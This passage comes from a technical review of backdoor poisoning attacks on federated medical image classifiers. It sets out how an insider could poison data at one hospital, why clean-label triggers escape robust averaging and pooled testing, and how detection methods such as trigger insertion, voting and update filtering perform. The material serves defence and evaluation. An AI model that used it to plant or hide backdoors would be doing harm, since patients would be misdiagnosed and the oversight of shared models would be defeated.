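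Poisoning more of the site's images did not always help the attacker. In the even split, the attack succeeded less often against both networks when the poisoned share rose from 60 to 90 per cent. Coduri suggests that such an extreme update conflicts with the honest ones, which partly cancel it. The drop may also have occurred because more than 90 per cent of the site's images then had the label "no tumour", so a local model could do well by always giving that answer, with little need to learn the square. Coduri ran each combination of settings only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

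Nearly every attack succeeded with two malicious sites, which together held about half of the images. A single hospital with half of a federation's cases might have a similar effect, though Coduri never tested a malicious site that large.

### Training only the final layer

A federation can also limit what any site can change. In a second set of experiments, Coduri froze every layer of the networks except the last, which turns the features the other layers extract into an answer. One malicious site then achieved a success rate of only 8 to 18 per cent with VGG-16 and 20 to 32 per cent with MobileNetV2 in the even split. Frozen layers cannot learn to detect a new mark, so the attacker can use only the features they already extract.

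The protection reduced accuracy even when there was no attack, from 94.4 to 86.0 per cent for VGG-16 and from 98.0 to 74.1 per cent for MobileNetV2. Few hospitals would accept a tumour classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time in exchange for some protection against an attack that may never happen. A network already trained on medical images might lose less accuracy.

Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, found a similar limit using simple sketches of things like clouds and T-shirts. They first trained a network centrally to 97.5 per cent accuracy, then let ten participants update only its final layer, which contained 1.3 per cent of its parameters. All ten took part in each of 50 rounds. The backdoor succeeded 21.9 per cent of the time with three malicious participants, 31.3 per cent with five and 54.7 per cent with all ten. Even with no honest participants, the frozen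 layers kept the attack from working on almost half the sketches. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.8 percentage points.

Freezing barely reduced accuracy here because training started from a model that already did the task well. Sketches are a much easier problem than medical images, though, so the result doesn't show that hospitals could get the benefit of freezing with as little loss of accuracy.

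### What the medical experiments leave out

Some other studies of medical federations report large effects from attacks that are not backdoors. Fime and colleagues report high attack success rates for a model trained by five simulated participants on tissue and organ images. They altered individual images to make the model misread them, without planting a trigger for it to learn, so these rates do not measure a backdoor. *Minimal data poisoning attack in federated learning for medical image classification* (2025) studies poisoned training data for chest X-rays, tissue slides and skin lesions. It reports that the attack lowers accuracy on the whole test set by 44 per cent, which a hospital would notice long before it noticed a backdoor.

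None of these experiments combines correct labels, a single malicious site and clinical data. Coduri's work comes closest, but it used false labels. The white square would probably work less well with correct labels, as simple triggers did in Zeng and colleagues' photograph experiments. A trigger designed for clean labels might do better than the square. To get a figure for its own model, a hospital network would have to run the test with its own number of sites, its own images and enough repeated runs to distinguish the attack's effect from chance.

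### Taking part in every round

Some researchers argue that laboratory tests overstate the danger of poisoning. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, repeated well-known attacks on images, text and tables under more realistic conditions. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong became unreliable or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance, and results varied much more between datasets.

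Much of Chen and colleagues' case concerns how often an attacker gets to contribute. Many earlier experiments assumed that malicious participants join every round, but in a federation of phones the server picks participants at random. If it picks 10 of 100 phones each round, a given phone has about a 0.001 per cent chance of being picked for five particular consecutive rounds. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 phones to be 99 per cent sure of having at least four in a round.

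Hospitals can join every round of training, so it is reasonable to assume that an attacker at one hospital does too. Chen and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, which is a good argument about phones, but they say they studied federations of devices. Their other findings apply better to hospitals, because hospitals also differ in their data and computing power, and an attack on them that succeeds in the final round of one experiment may also have failed a few rounds earlier.

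Experiments by Lian and colleagues suggest how much repeated participation could matter. They simulated 100 participants, with the server choosing ten at random in each of 200 rounds. On CIFAR-10, four attackers had a success rate about 35 percentage points higher than one attacker using the same trigger. The four attackers also sent more poisoned updates, because they could expect to be chosen 80 times in total, compared with 20 times for a lone attacker.

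To test whether the number of attackers or the number of contributions mattered, Lian and colleagues compared one attacker who sent four enlarged updates with four attackers who sent one each. The lone attacker came within 6.1 points of the group. Judged by number of contributions, a hospital in a ten-member federation would be in a strong position. It would have the same weight in each round as one of the simulated participants but would contribute in all 200 rounds, more than twice as often as the four attackers together. This comparison can't be used to estimate a success rate for hospitals, but the weakness of a lone phone isn't evidence that a lone hospital would also be weak.

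A federation also can't assume that its software will limit a hospital's influence. Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms from companies and universities. All of them offer FedAvg, but for 11 they list no built-in protection against malicious updates. Existing protections inspect or constrain updates at the server, which has its own difficulties.

### Do a few hundred cases always suffice?

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) claim in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical model whatever the size of its dataset, typically with a success rate of at least 60 per cent. If they are right, a large federation is not safer than a small one just because it has more training data. In their main example, an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million (0.025 per cent),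 and the model begins to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients.

Abtahi and colleagues constructed eight hypothetical attack scenarios from published security research, including one in which a single compromised institution poisons a federated model that analyzes tissue slides. They estimate that discovering this attack would take more than a year and that discovering many others would take 6 to 12 months. These times are projections, since they had no real incidents to measure.

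The claim that only the absolute number of poisoned samples matters has a narrower basis than its wording suggests. The preprint *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to October 2025 research on poisoned documents in a training corpus. The published version cites one study for it, which it elsewhere lists as evidence on language models. Poisoned text enters the training of a single language model directly, whereas a hospital's poisoned images affect a shared image classifier only after averaging across hospitals.

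There is some reason to expect the finding to carry over. Honest cases without the trigger barely counteract the backdoor, so adding another million of them may do little to weaken it. Averaging protects less than it appears to for the same reason. But under FedAvg, new cases at other hospitals also reduce the attacker's weight. In the toy model, doubling the federation's data without changing the attacker's site or its number of poisoned cases cuts that weight from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and the level reached with erosion drops from 34 to 20 per cent.

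Coduri's results provide a better test. In one experiment, a single site poisoned 684 images, and in another, two sites poisoned 685 between them, with everything else the same.

| What the sites trained | 684 poisoned images at one site | 685 poisoned images across two sites |
|---|---|---|
| All of VGG-16 | 44% | 99% |
| All of MobileNetV2 | 69% | 93% |
| Final layer of VGG-16 | 12% | 14% |
| Final layer of MobileNetV2 | 30% | 35% |

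The number of poisoned images predicted the attack's success quite well when the sites trained only the final layer, but poorly when they trained the whole network. With whole-network training, the attack worked much better when two of the four models in the average had learned the trigger than when only one had. The final-layer result agrees with Perifanis and Pavlidis, who also trained only that layer and concluded that the amount of poisoned data reaching the average explained the attack's strength. A likely reason for the difference is that a final layer is a simple weighted sum, so contributions from different sites add up, whereas a full network has to build a detector for the trigger, which averaging can break.

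The number of cases an attack needs also depends on the images. In clean-label experiments by Yang and colleagues, it ranged from 20 for CIFAR-10 to 520 for IN-100. A figure of 100 to 500 is therefore plausible for some medical models, but there is no good evidence that it holds for all of them or for federations of every size.

Still, Abtahi and colleagues are right that a tiny share of the total is not reassuring. If the million images in their example came from 50 hospitals of equal size, the insider's hospital would have 20,000, and the 250 poisoned images would be 1.25 per cent of them. This local share is 50 times their share of the whole, and it is the one that matters for the hospital's local training. It should also make the poisoned images easier to find in that hospital's data.

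### After the hospital leaves

If the federation expels the hospital on suspicion, or the hospital leaves for another reason, the shared model's parameters still include the hospital's past updates, and later rounds build on them.

After the hospital leaves, the backdoor fades only if honest training erodes the model's response to the trigger. In the toy model without erosion, the backdoor's strength stays at 92 per cent however long the others continue training. With 5 per cent erosion per round, it halves about every 14 rounds, so a backdoor that had levelled off at 34 per cent would fall to about 3 per cent after 45 rounds. In either case, if the federation stops training soon after the hospital leaves, the model goes into use with the backdoor almost intact.

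A backdoor that has a high success rate while the attacker is still contributing may not last after the attacker stops. Lian and colleagues use "persistence" only for success measured after the last malicious update, when only honest participants have continued training. Of the 19 studies of multi-participant backdoors they reviewed, 12 did not report this test.

Backdoors vary widely in how well they survive later honest training. After 120 honest rounds, one attack with 14 malicious participants still had a success rate of 99.5 per cent on handwritten digits, but 79.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 57.8 per cent on traffic signs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Lian and colleagues, four attackers kept their lead of about 35 points over a lone attacker through 100 honest rounds. A backdoor planted with a single enlarged update was less durable, starting only 4 points behind one planted by four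 attackers and ending 22.8 points behind. If medical models behave the same way, a hospital that has contributed for months would leave a longer-lasting backdoor than one that took part briefly.

A short period of extra training on trusted data may not remove a backdoor. Lian and colleagues tried this with 100 clean images on models that four attackers had backdoored, and the backdoors remained.

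The safer remedy is to restore a version of the model from before the hospital began using altered data and retrain without that hospital. This is possible only if the federation kept old versions and knows roughly when the tampering began. If the hospital's data were poisoned in the first round, there is no clean version to restore, and the other hospitals have to start from the beginning.

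## What local and pooled test sets reveal about a rare trigger

A test set can reveal a backdoor's errors only if it contains triggered non-target cases, meaning cases that carry the trigger but belong to a class other than the target. In the chest X-ray example, these are marked films of diseased chests. A hospital could test a backdoored model on thousands of unmarked films and thousands of marked films of healthy chests without seeing any of these errors.

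A federation can score the shared model on each hospital's held-out cases separately, giving one local result per hospital, or on all the cases together, giving one pooled result. Pooling doesn't require hospitals to share images, because each can count its own errors and send only the counts. The pooled result varies less by chance because it rests on more cases, but it mixes hospitals where the trigger occurs with hospitals where it doesn't.

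### The poisoned hospital's own test

In an earlier example, an insider marked 200 normal films at a hospital with 10,000 films. Suppose the hospital sets aside a random fifth of its films for testing. The 2,000 test films include about 40 marked ones, all of healthy chests. A model without the backdoor that wrongly reports disease in 10 per cent of healthy chests would misread about four of the 40. The backdoored model calls all 40 normal, which raises the hospital's measured accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Anyone who compared the results for marked and unmarked films would conclude that the model reads marked films especially well.

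The insider might instead alter only films that the hospital has already assigned to training. The test set then contains no marked films, so the backdoor does not affect the test result.

In both cases the test set lacks marked films of diseased chests. The attacker has good reason to keep such films out of the archive, because they would weaken the trigger during training. Only hospitals where the mark happens to appear on diseased patients' films could notice the backdoor, and the poisoned hospital is probably not one of them.

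### A rare trigger at one hospital and at twenty

The effect of a rare trigger on a test result is easy to calculate. Suppose a hospital's test set has *n* diseased cases, and a share *q* of them carry the trigger. The backdoored model misses a share *a* of the triggered cases, which is the attack success rate, and a share *b* of the others, which is the ordinary miss rate. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that it recognises, is then

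$$(1-q)(1-b) + q(1-a) = 1 - b - q(a-b)$$

A sound model would have a sensitivity of 1 − *b*, so the backdoor lowers it by *q*(*a* − *b*). Whether anyone can see this depends on how much the result varies by chance. The usual measure of that variation is the standard error, which for a sound model is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b(1-b)}{n}}$$

Now suppose *K* hospitals pool their results, each with *n* diseased cases, and the trigger appears on diseased patients' films at *m* of them. Pooling dilutes the fall to *m*/*K* of its local size and divides the standard error by √*K*. The ratio of the fall to its standard error becomes

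$$\frac{\frac{m}{K}\,q(a-b)}{\sqrt{b(1-b)/(Kn)}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{K}} \cdot \frac{q(a-b)}{\sqrt{b(1-b)/n}}$$

The last fraction is the same ratio at a single affected hospital, so pooling makes the backdoor easier to see only if *m* is greater than √*K*. In a federation of 20 hospitals, the trigger would have to occur at five or more.

The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical federation of 20 hospitals, each with 400 diseased test cases. The trigger appears in 0.5 per cent of the diseased cases at each affected hospital. The attack success rate is 90 per cent and the ordinary miss rate is 10 per cent.

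| Test set | Diseased cases with the trigger | Fall in sensitivity | Standard error | Fall divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One affected hospital | 2 of 400 | 0.4 points | 1.5 points | 0.27 |
| All hospitals, one affected | 2 of 8,000 | 0.02 points | 0.34 points | 0.06 |
| All hospitals, five affected | 10 of 8,000 | 0.1 points | 0.34 points | 0.30 |
| All hospitals, all affected | 40 of 8,000 | 0.4 points | 0.34 points | 1.19 |

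None of these results would reliably reveal the backdoor. At the affected hospital, a model without the backdoor would miss about 40 diseased cases, and chance would typically move that number up or down by six. The backdoor adds 1.6 misses on average. Even if every hospital were affected, it would add 32 misses to an expected 800, and chance typically moves that total by 27.

A common threshold for an alarm is a fall of two standard errors. For the expected fall to reach it in a single hospital's test, the trigger would have to be on about 3.8 per cent of that hospital's diseased cases. In the pooled test, the trigger would have to be on 0.84 per cent of diseased cases if all hospitals were affected, or about 17 per cent of one hospital's diseased cases if only that hospital was. Even at these rates, detection would be unreliable, because the measured fall would be below the threshold about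 half the time.

If only one hospital is affected, pooling the test sets always weakens the signal. When that hospital holds a fraction *f* of all diseased test cases, pooling multiplies its signal-to-noise ratio by √*f*, so a hospital with half the cases would keep 71 per cent of its ratio. A federation should therefore keep the local results even if it also publishes a pooled result.

The most favourable row of the table is also the least plausible, because if every hospital's test set includes diseased films with the mark, their training sets probably do too. The honest hospitals' films would then train the model to ignore the mark. A trigger could become common after training, for example if many hospitals bought a new X-ray machine that prints a similar mark, but test sets collected earlier would not include those films.

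The calculation assumes that the ordinary miss rate is known and equal at all hospitals, although in practice a federation has to estimate it. It also assumes that marked patients are no harder to diagnose than others and that the cases are independent, so ten films of one patient shouldn't count as ten cases. Most departures from these assumptions would make a small fall even harder to interpret.

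If hospitals used the model on 100,000 diseased patients a year, and 0.5 per cent of their films had the mark, a fall of 0.4 points would mean 400 more missed cases than with a sound model. If the trigger never occurs in honest data, *q* is zero. The backdoor would then cause no accidental misses, and no test set of any size would show its errors, but the attacker could still put the mark on a chosen patient's film.

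### Breaking the results down by subgroup

Overall sensitivity hides the backdoor because unmarked films greatly outnumber marked ones. If all 20 hospitals in the example had recorded the mark, they could detect the backdoor by pooling the marked diseased films separately. The backdoored model would miss about 36 of the 40, compared with four for a model without the backdoor.

Medical researchers call this general problem hidden stratification. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term for unrecognised subsets of cases that can affect a model's performance. In their tests, a model for detecting pneumothorax on chest X-rays had an overall AUC of 0.87, but 0.94 on cases with a chest drain and only 0.77 on cases without one. Since 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases had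 a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated. Another model detected 98.1 per cent of hip fractures overall but only 90 per cent of the 38 subtle ones.

These subsets were much larger than the set of cases carrying a rare trigger would be. The pneumothorax cases without a drain made up a fifth of their class, and the subtle fractures 6 per cent. A subset of 0.5 per cent affects the overall result far less.

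Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden subsets, and each has trouble with a rare trigger. In the first, experts list the important subsets in advance and label the test cases accordingly. This finds only the subsets they listed, and an attacker's mark is unlikely to be among them.

A specialist can also look through the model's mistakes for a pattern. This is how a radiologist noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no drain. In the example federation, however, a reviewer at an affected hospital would look through about 42 missed cases and find the mark on roughly two. If every hospital were affected, there would be 36 marked films among all the misses, but each reviewer would still see only about two. Reviewers would have to describe incidental markings in a common form before anyone could compare them across hospitals.

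Software can also group cases that the model represents similarly and compare the groups' error rates. For pneumothorax, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that 17 per cent of cases in a high-error group had a drain, compared with 84 per cent in a low-error group. When they applied the method to bone X-rays, 29 per cent of the high-error group and 26 per cent of the low-error group had metal implants, a difference too small to be useful. They considered only groups of more than 100 cases, so two marked films could not have formed their own group.

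*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) objects more broadly to this kind of grouping because training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant image features. This objection is weaker for backdoors, because a network must detect the trigger to respond to it.

Hospitals more often break down test results by information they already record. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises reporting results separately for relevant patient groups and for different scanners, which requires a test set that includes this information. This could expose a trigger closely tied to one machine. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* points out that such breakdowns miss failures caused by image features that nobody entered in the clinical logs. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly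 notes that subgroup failures in medical imaging often result from features peculiar to one site and don't always match the information available to developers. A trigger such as a small mark in the corner of a film could easily be one of these unrecorded features.

### False alarms from many comparisons

Every additional breakdown also creates another chance of a false alarm. If 20 hospitals each raise an alarm when sensitivity falls two standard errors below the expected value, a sound model will trigger at least one alarm 37 per cent of the time, assuming the comparisons are independent. If each hospital instead checks ten subgroups, the 200 comparisons will produce four or five false alarms on average.

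A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes a real backdoor harder to find. With 200 comparisons, a threshold of about 3.5 standard errors keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5 per cent. For a hospital with 400 diseased test cases, the expected fall would reach this threshold only if the trigger were on about 6.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent with the looser threshold.

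Very small subgroups can also produce suspicious results by chance. If two diseased films have the mark, a sound model with a 10 per cent miss rate would miss both only 1 per cent of the time, so missing both looks suspicious. But a hospital that checked 100 features, each found on two diseased films, could expect one such result from a sound model. Breakdowns by site are harder to interpret because differences in equipment and patients make even a sound model less accurate at some hospitals than at others. Comparing each hospital's result with its own earlier results avoids part of this problem.

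A federation can tolerate some false alarms if it can check them easily. When an alarm concerns a particular mark, the federation can add that mark to other films and see whether the model's predictions change.

### The trigger-insertion test

In a trigger-insertion test, the hospital adds a suspected trigger to copies of cases from classes other than the target and checks whether the model's answers change. Suppose the model normally misses 10 per cent of diseased cases. Given 60 films of diseased chests without the trigger, it misses about six. The hospital then adds the trigger to copies of the same films and runs the model again. A sound model would still miss about six, but a model with a backdoor that has a 90 per cent success rate would miss about 54.

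The test is efficient because every film in it is a triggered non-target case. To collect 60 such films from ordinary patients, with the mark on 0.5 per cent of diseased cases, hospitals would need about 12,000 diseased patients. Because all hospitals have the same shared model, an honest hospital can run the test on its own patients' films without help from any other hospital, including the one under suspicion.

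The hospital should also add a harmless mark of similar size to another set of copies. If each mark makes the model miss more disease, the model may simply be sensitive to any change to the film. That explanation is much less likely if only the suspected mark has an effect.

A weaker backdoor would produce a smaller change, but the hospital could still measure it. If the backdoor worked about half the time, as in one of Coduri's experiments, the hospital would see about 30 misses among its 60 films instead of six. An even weaker backdoor might change the answer only for subtle cases, so the 60 films should include some. The hospital should also compare the model's scores for each film with and without the mark. If the mark consistently moves the scores of diseased films towards "normal", that is a warning even if no answer changes.

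The main limitation is that the hospital must already know or guess the trigger. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, note that defenders cannot measure a backdoor's success rate directly, because only the attacker knows which inputs activate it. The hospital can look for candidate triggers by breaking down test results or auditing the training data. The inserted copy of the trigger must also closely resemble the original, or the test could miss the backdoor.

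A positive result shows that the model responds to the mark, but not that anyone planted it, since a natural shortcut would produce the same result.

### When a test finds no failures

Even if the mark changes no answers, the backdoor might still work occasionally. A simple formula from medical statistics, the rule of three, gives an upper limit on how often. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives

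$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. They gave 3/*n* as the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval when *n* exceeds 30. For example, a surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations could not rule out a death rate of 3 per cent.

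For a trigger-insertion test, the hospital should start with films that the model reads correctly without the mark, so that any miss after the mark is added counts as a failure. If the mark changes none of 60 correct answers, the upper limit on its success rate is about 5 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take 300 films.

The *n* in the formula counts only triggered non-target cases, so a pooled test on 8,000 unmarked films adds nothing to it. Suppose a hospital's test set includes two marked films of diseased chests. Even if the model classifies both correctly, the sample is too small for the rule of three, and the exact equation still gives an upper limit of 78 per cent.

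The limit also applies only to the mark the hospital tested and to films like those it used. A result from adult films taken on one machine may not hold for children's films taken on another.

### Letting software guess the trigger

If nobody has a candidate for a trigger-insertion test, software can search for one. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, ARGUS, for participants who exchange models directly with their neighbours instead of through a server. For each possible answer, a participant searches for a small patch that, when added to its own images, makes a neighbour's model give that answer. If the patch works often enough, the participant becomes suspicious of the model.

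The guesses produce many false alarms when participants have different kinds of data. A participant with mostly one class of images tends to send a model that leans towards that class, and a patch can exploit this even if nobody planted a backdoor. In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs with two attackers among 16 participants, participants using only the local check rejected 43.5 per cent of all updates when their data were similar and 82 per cent when the data were very uneven. The check stopped the backdoor, but in the uneven case accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than with a perfect defence that rejected only the attackers.

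ARGUS therefore has neighbours compare their guesses at the trigger. If a model has a real backdoor, participants should find patches of similar shape and position, because they are all recovering the same trigger. False alarms come from each participant's own data, so the patterns don't match. When participants rejected an update only if enough neighbours had found a similar patch, the rejection rate with very uneven data fell from 82 to 14 per cent. The attack success rate was 6.9 per cent, compared with 78 per cent with no defence, and accuracy was within three points of the perfect defence.

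Hospitals could use the same idea to decide which local alarms to investigate. But the attackers in these experiments used false labels and a small square as the trigger. Biswas and colleagues say their method doesn't cover triggers that are natural features of a scene. The method also requires participants to inspect each other's individual models, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

### Having the sites vote on each new model

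BaFFLe looks for a backdoor's side effects on ordinary cases, so it does not need triggered ones. It also does not need individual updates, which makes it compatible with secure aggregation. After each round, the server picks ten participants at random and sends them the new shared model along with recent versions that earlier voters accepted. Each of the ten tests all the models on its own data and votes on whether the new one looks suspicious.

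For every class, the participant calculates the share of its test cases that belong to the class but that the model assigns elsewhere, and the share that the model wrongly assigns to the class. It then compares the latest change in these two error rates with the changes in earlier rounds, and votes to reject the new model if the latest change is unusually far from the others. If enough participants vote to reject the model, the server discards it and keeps the previous version.

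Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe, in which participants vote on whether to reject an update, with 100 participants on CIFAR-10 and 3,550 on a set of handwritten characters. A single attacker sent an update designed to replace the shared model with a backdoored one, and none of the voters had images that would activate the backdoor. When each voter looked back over 20 changes to the model and five votes were enough to reject, BaFFLe caught every attack on a mature model. On CIFAR-10 it also rejected 2 to 4 per cent of honest updates, compared with 11 to 19 per cent when the server did the check alone. It still caught nearly all attacks when the attacker knew about the defence.

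These results are good, but they came from attacks that are easier to notice than the one considered here. In the handwriting experiments, the attacker made the model misread an entire class, which an ordinary test set would reveal. The CIFAR-10 backdoor was narrower, making the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. But the attacker installed it all at once by replacing the shared model, which disturbed the model's ordinary errors. An insider who only alters a hospital's data would change the shared model gradually, as in the toy model. After enough rounds, every earlier version used for comparison would also contain the backdoor.

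Comparing versions on the same cases reduces noise because cases that both versions misread cancel out. If an honest round changes the answers for 1 per cent of a hospital's 400 diseased cases, equally often in either direction, chance would typically move the number of misses by two instead of six. But even a full-strength backdoor that appeared in a single round, with the trigger on two of the 400 cases, would add only 1.6 misses.

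Correct labels should make the side effects smaller still, since the clean-label attack by Yang and colleagues barely affected accuracy on ordinary images. Andreina and colleagues did not test a clean-label attack. This omission is common. In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025 and found that most tested only attacks with false labels. Most also did not discuss what the defence does to a model that has no backdoor.

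*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested BaFFLe independently and found weaker results. The test used ten participants and data with false labels, and the trigger was a small square on images or an added word in text. BaFFLe worked better on text than on images, and the attack visibly changed the model's ordinary errors only on text. When four of the ten participants attacked in successive rounds, the attack's success rate still averaged above 45 per cent, about 25 points lower than with no defence.

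That comparison may be somewhat unfair to BaFFLe. Zhang and colleagues were proposing a rival method, and they tested BaFFLe with four attackers in ten, more than the three that Andreina and colleagues estimated its voting could withstand. In this part of the test, the voters also looked back over only ten changes. Andreina and colleagues had already found that, on the handwriting data, BaFFLe missed every attack with ten changes and caught them all with 20. A hospital network would have to choose such settings without knowing what attack to expect.

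Voting may still work when hospitals' data differ. *FLShield* (2023), a later defence that also relies on participants to validate, worked well on small images of clothing even though each validator's data came mostly from one class. The small number of hospitals may be a greater obstacle, since a federation of four cannot use a threshold of five votes out of ten. If it requires two votes to reject a model, so that one dishonest hospital cannot block training alone, two of the three honest hospitals must notice the problem.

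Voting can detect a problem in the shared model, but it does not identify which hospital caused it. Rejecting the model discards the honest hospitals' work from that round as well. If the poisoned hospital takes part in every round, the next version may have the same problem, and training could stall until the federation finds the source.

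## What the coordinating server can detect in updates and in the model

The server is better placed than the sites to find out which hospital planted a backdoor. Unless the federation uses secure aggregation, the server receives each hospital's update separately and can compare the updates before combining them. It can also examine the combined model, though examining it can reveal only whether a backdoor survived averaging, not which hospital planted it.

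### Robust averages

The simplest defence changes the averaging rule without trying to identify the malicious site. For each parameter, the server can take the median of the sites' changes or a trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest changes and averages the rest. Suppose five hospitals change a parameter by −0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.50. The ordinary mean is 0.104, almost all of it due to the last hospital. The median is 0.01, and so is the trimmed mean if the server drops one value at each end.

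In the earlier simple model, where honest hospitals never change the parameter for the mark, either rule would stop a lone attacker completely. But in a real network, honest hospitals change the parameters that respond to the mark, each by a different amount. If the fifth hospital had sent 0.015 instead of 0.50, its change would have fallen within the honest range and the trimmed mean would have kept it.

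Both rules also discard what the model could learn from only one hospital. If one of the five treats a rare lung disease, the parameters that only its patients affect will also have a median change of zero, so the median cannot be used to distinguish a rare disease from a planted mark.

### Clustering, clipping and noise

*FLAME* (2021) combines a filter with two limits on whatever passes it. In each round, the server does the following.

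1. It calculates the cosine distance between every two sites' models:

$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here *u* and *v* are the two lists of parameters, treated as vectors. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths.

2. It groups models that lie close together, keeps the majority group and discards the rest.

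3. It measures the length of each site's update, takes the median length, and shrinks any longer update to that length. If the median is 4, it multiplies an update of length 10 by 0.4. This is called clipping.

4. It averages the remaining models and adds random noise to every parameter, in proportion to the median length.

Clipping is useful against an attacker who enlarges an update. It does much less against an insider who alters only the data, because ordinary training produces an update of normal length. Adding noise may weaken a faint backdoor, but it also weakens what the model learned from the honest hospitals.

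### Comparison with trusted data

In *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small clean dataset of its own. Each round, it trains the shared model on these cases to produce a trusted update, *g*₀, and compares each site's update *g_i* with it. The combined update is

$$g = \frac{\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i}{\sum_i T_i}, \qquad T_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0)\big)$$

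The trust score *T_i* is 1 if the site's update points the same way as the server's and 0 if it is perpendicular or points away. The fraction inside the sum rescales every update to the length of the server's own, so an attacker gains nothing by enlarging an update. In tests on six datasets, *FLTrust* trained models with a large share of malicious participants, and these were as good as the models FedAvg produced without an attack.

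Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *FAROS* that keeping a dataset at the server contradicts the purpose of federated learning. A health ministry could probably meet that objection by using public X-rays. The harder problem is that the server's X-rays define what counts as normal, so if they all show adults, a children's hospital will get a low score for an honest update.

### Why a correctly labelled update looks ordinary

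All these methods assume that a backdoored update differs from honest ones by more than honest ones differ from each other. That assumption is less likely to hold for a clean-label attack by an insider. If the insider marks 200 of a hospital's 10,000 films, the model still learns from the other 9,800 what it would have learned without the attack. The 200 marked films also show real healthy chests and have correct labels, so most of what the model learns from them is sound, except for its response to the mark.

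A trigger might barely change the cosine similarity between updates, as an invented example shows. Suppose each update has a part of length 1 that all hospitals share, and a perpendicular part of length 1 that reflects the hospital's own scanner and patients. The cosine similarity between two honest updates is then 0.5. If the trigger adds another perpendicular part of length 0.1 to one of them, the similarity falls to 0.499. If an honest hospital's scanner is so unusual that its own part has length 2, its similarity to an ordinary hospital is 0.316, so it stands out far more than the attacker does.

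Comparing updates would be much more useful if all hospitals had identical data, because the honest updates would have a similarity of 1 to each other and the attacker's would have a similarity of 0.995 to the rest. Results from simulations in which every participant holds the same mix of data are therefore a poor guide to how well the comparison works with real hospitals.

In the example, a server that dropped the least similar update would discard the honest hospital's update and keep the poisoned one. If it did so every round, the backdoor would remain and the shared model would learn nothing from the honest hospital. The model would probably be less accurate for patients like that hospital's, who may be children or people with a rare condition.

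### A test that included correct labels

Few researchers have tested such defences on a clean-label trigger. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, did so while presenting a filter called MESAS. For each site, MESAS takes six measurements, both for the whole network and for each layer:

- the length of the update
- the cosine distance between the site's model and the previous shared model
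- the number of parameters that increased
- the variance of the parameters
- the largest change to any parameter
- the smallest change other than zero

For each measurement, MESAS finds the median across sites and checks whether the values above it are spread in the same way as those below it. It uses three statistical tests to compare their average distance from the median, variance and overall distribution. It also looks for any value more than three standard deviations out. If any test is significant, MESAS splits the sites into two clusters, discards the smaller one and repeats the process until no test is significant.

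In the clean-label experiment, 20 simulated participants each had 2,560 CIFAR-10 photographs, split equally among ten classes. After 50 honest rounds, nine participants added a small square to training images of the target class without changing the labels. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, the backdoor worked on only 11.9 per cent of triggered images after averaging, so the researchers raised the rate to 50 per cent. The 50 per cent probably refers to the target-class images, since only a tenth of each participant's images were in that class. The table shows the results after one round.

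| How the server combined the updates | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, honest participants only | 1.9% | 63.6% |
| FedAvg, all participants | 38.9% | 64.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 41.1% | 64.1% |
| Median | 25.7% | 53.6% |
| FLAME | 77.1% | 60.0% |
| FLTrust | 37.8% | 63.4% |
| MESAS | 3.7% | 62.2% |

The trimmed mean and FLTrust made almost no difference. The median weakened the backdoor somewhat but lowered accuracy by more than ten points. FLAME made the attack twice as successful, presumably because its filter discarded models from honest participants and kept those from attackers. Nine of the 20 participants were attacking together, which is difficult for any rule that relies on a majority. A median might do better against a single malicious hospital, but this table does not show whether it would.

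MESAS nearly eliminated the backdoor, but it also discarded nine of the 11 honest updates (81 per cent), so the new model averaged only two participants' updates. Krauß and Dmitrienko blame an unlucky combination of the maximum number of attackers and one honest outlier, which they say they could not reproduce on purpose. Accuracy hardly fell because every participant had the same mix of photographs. If the participants were 11 hospitals with different patients, two of them could not represent the rest.

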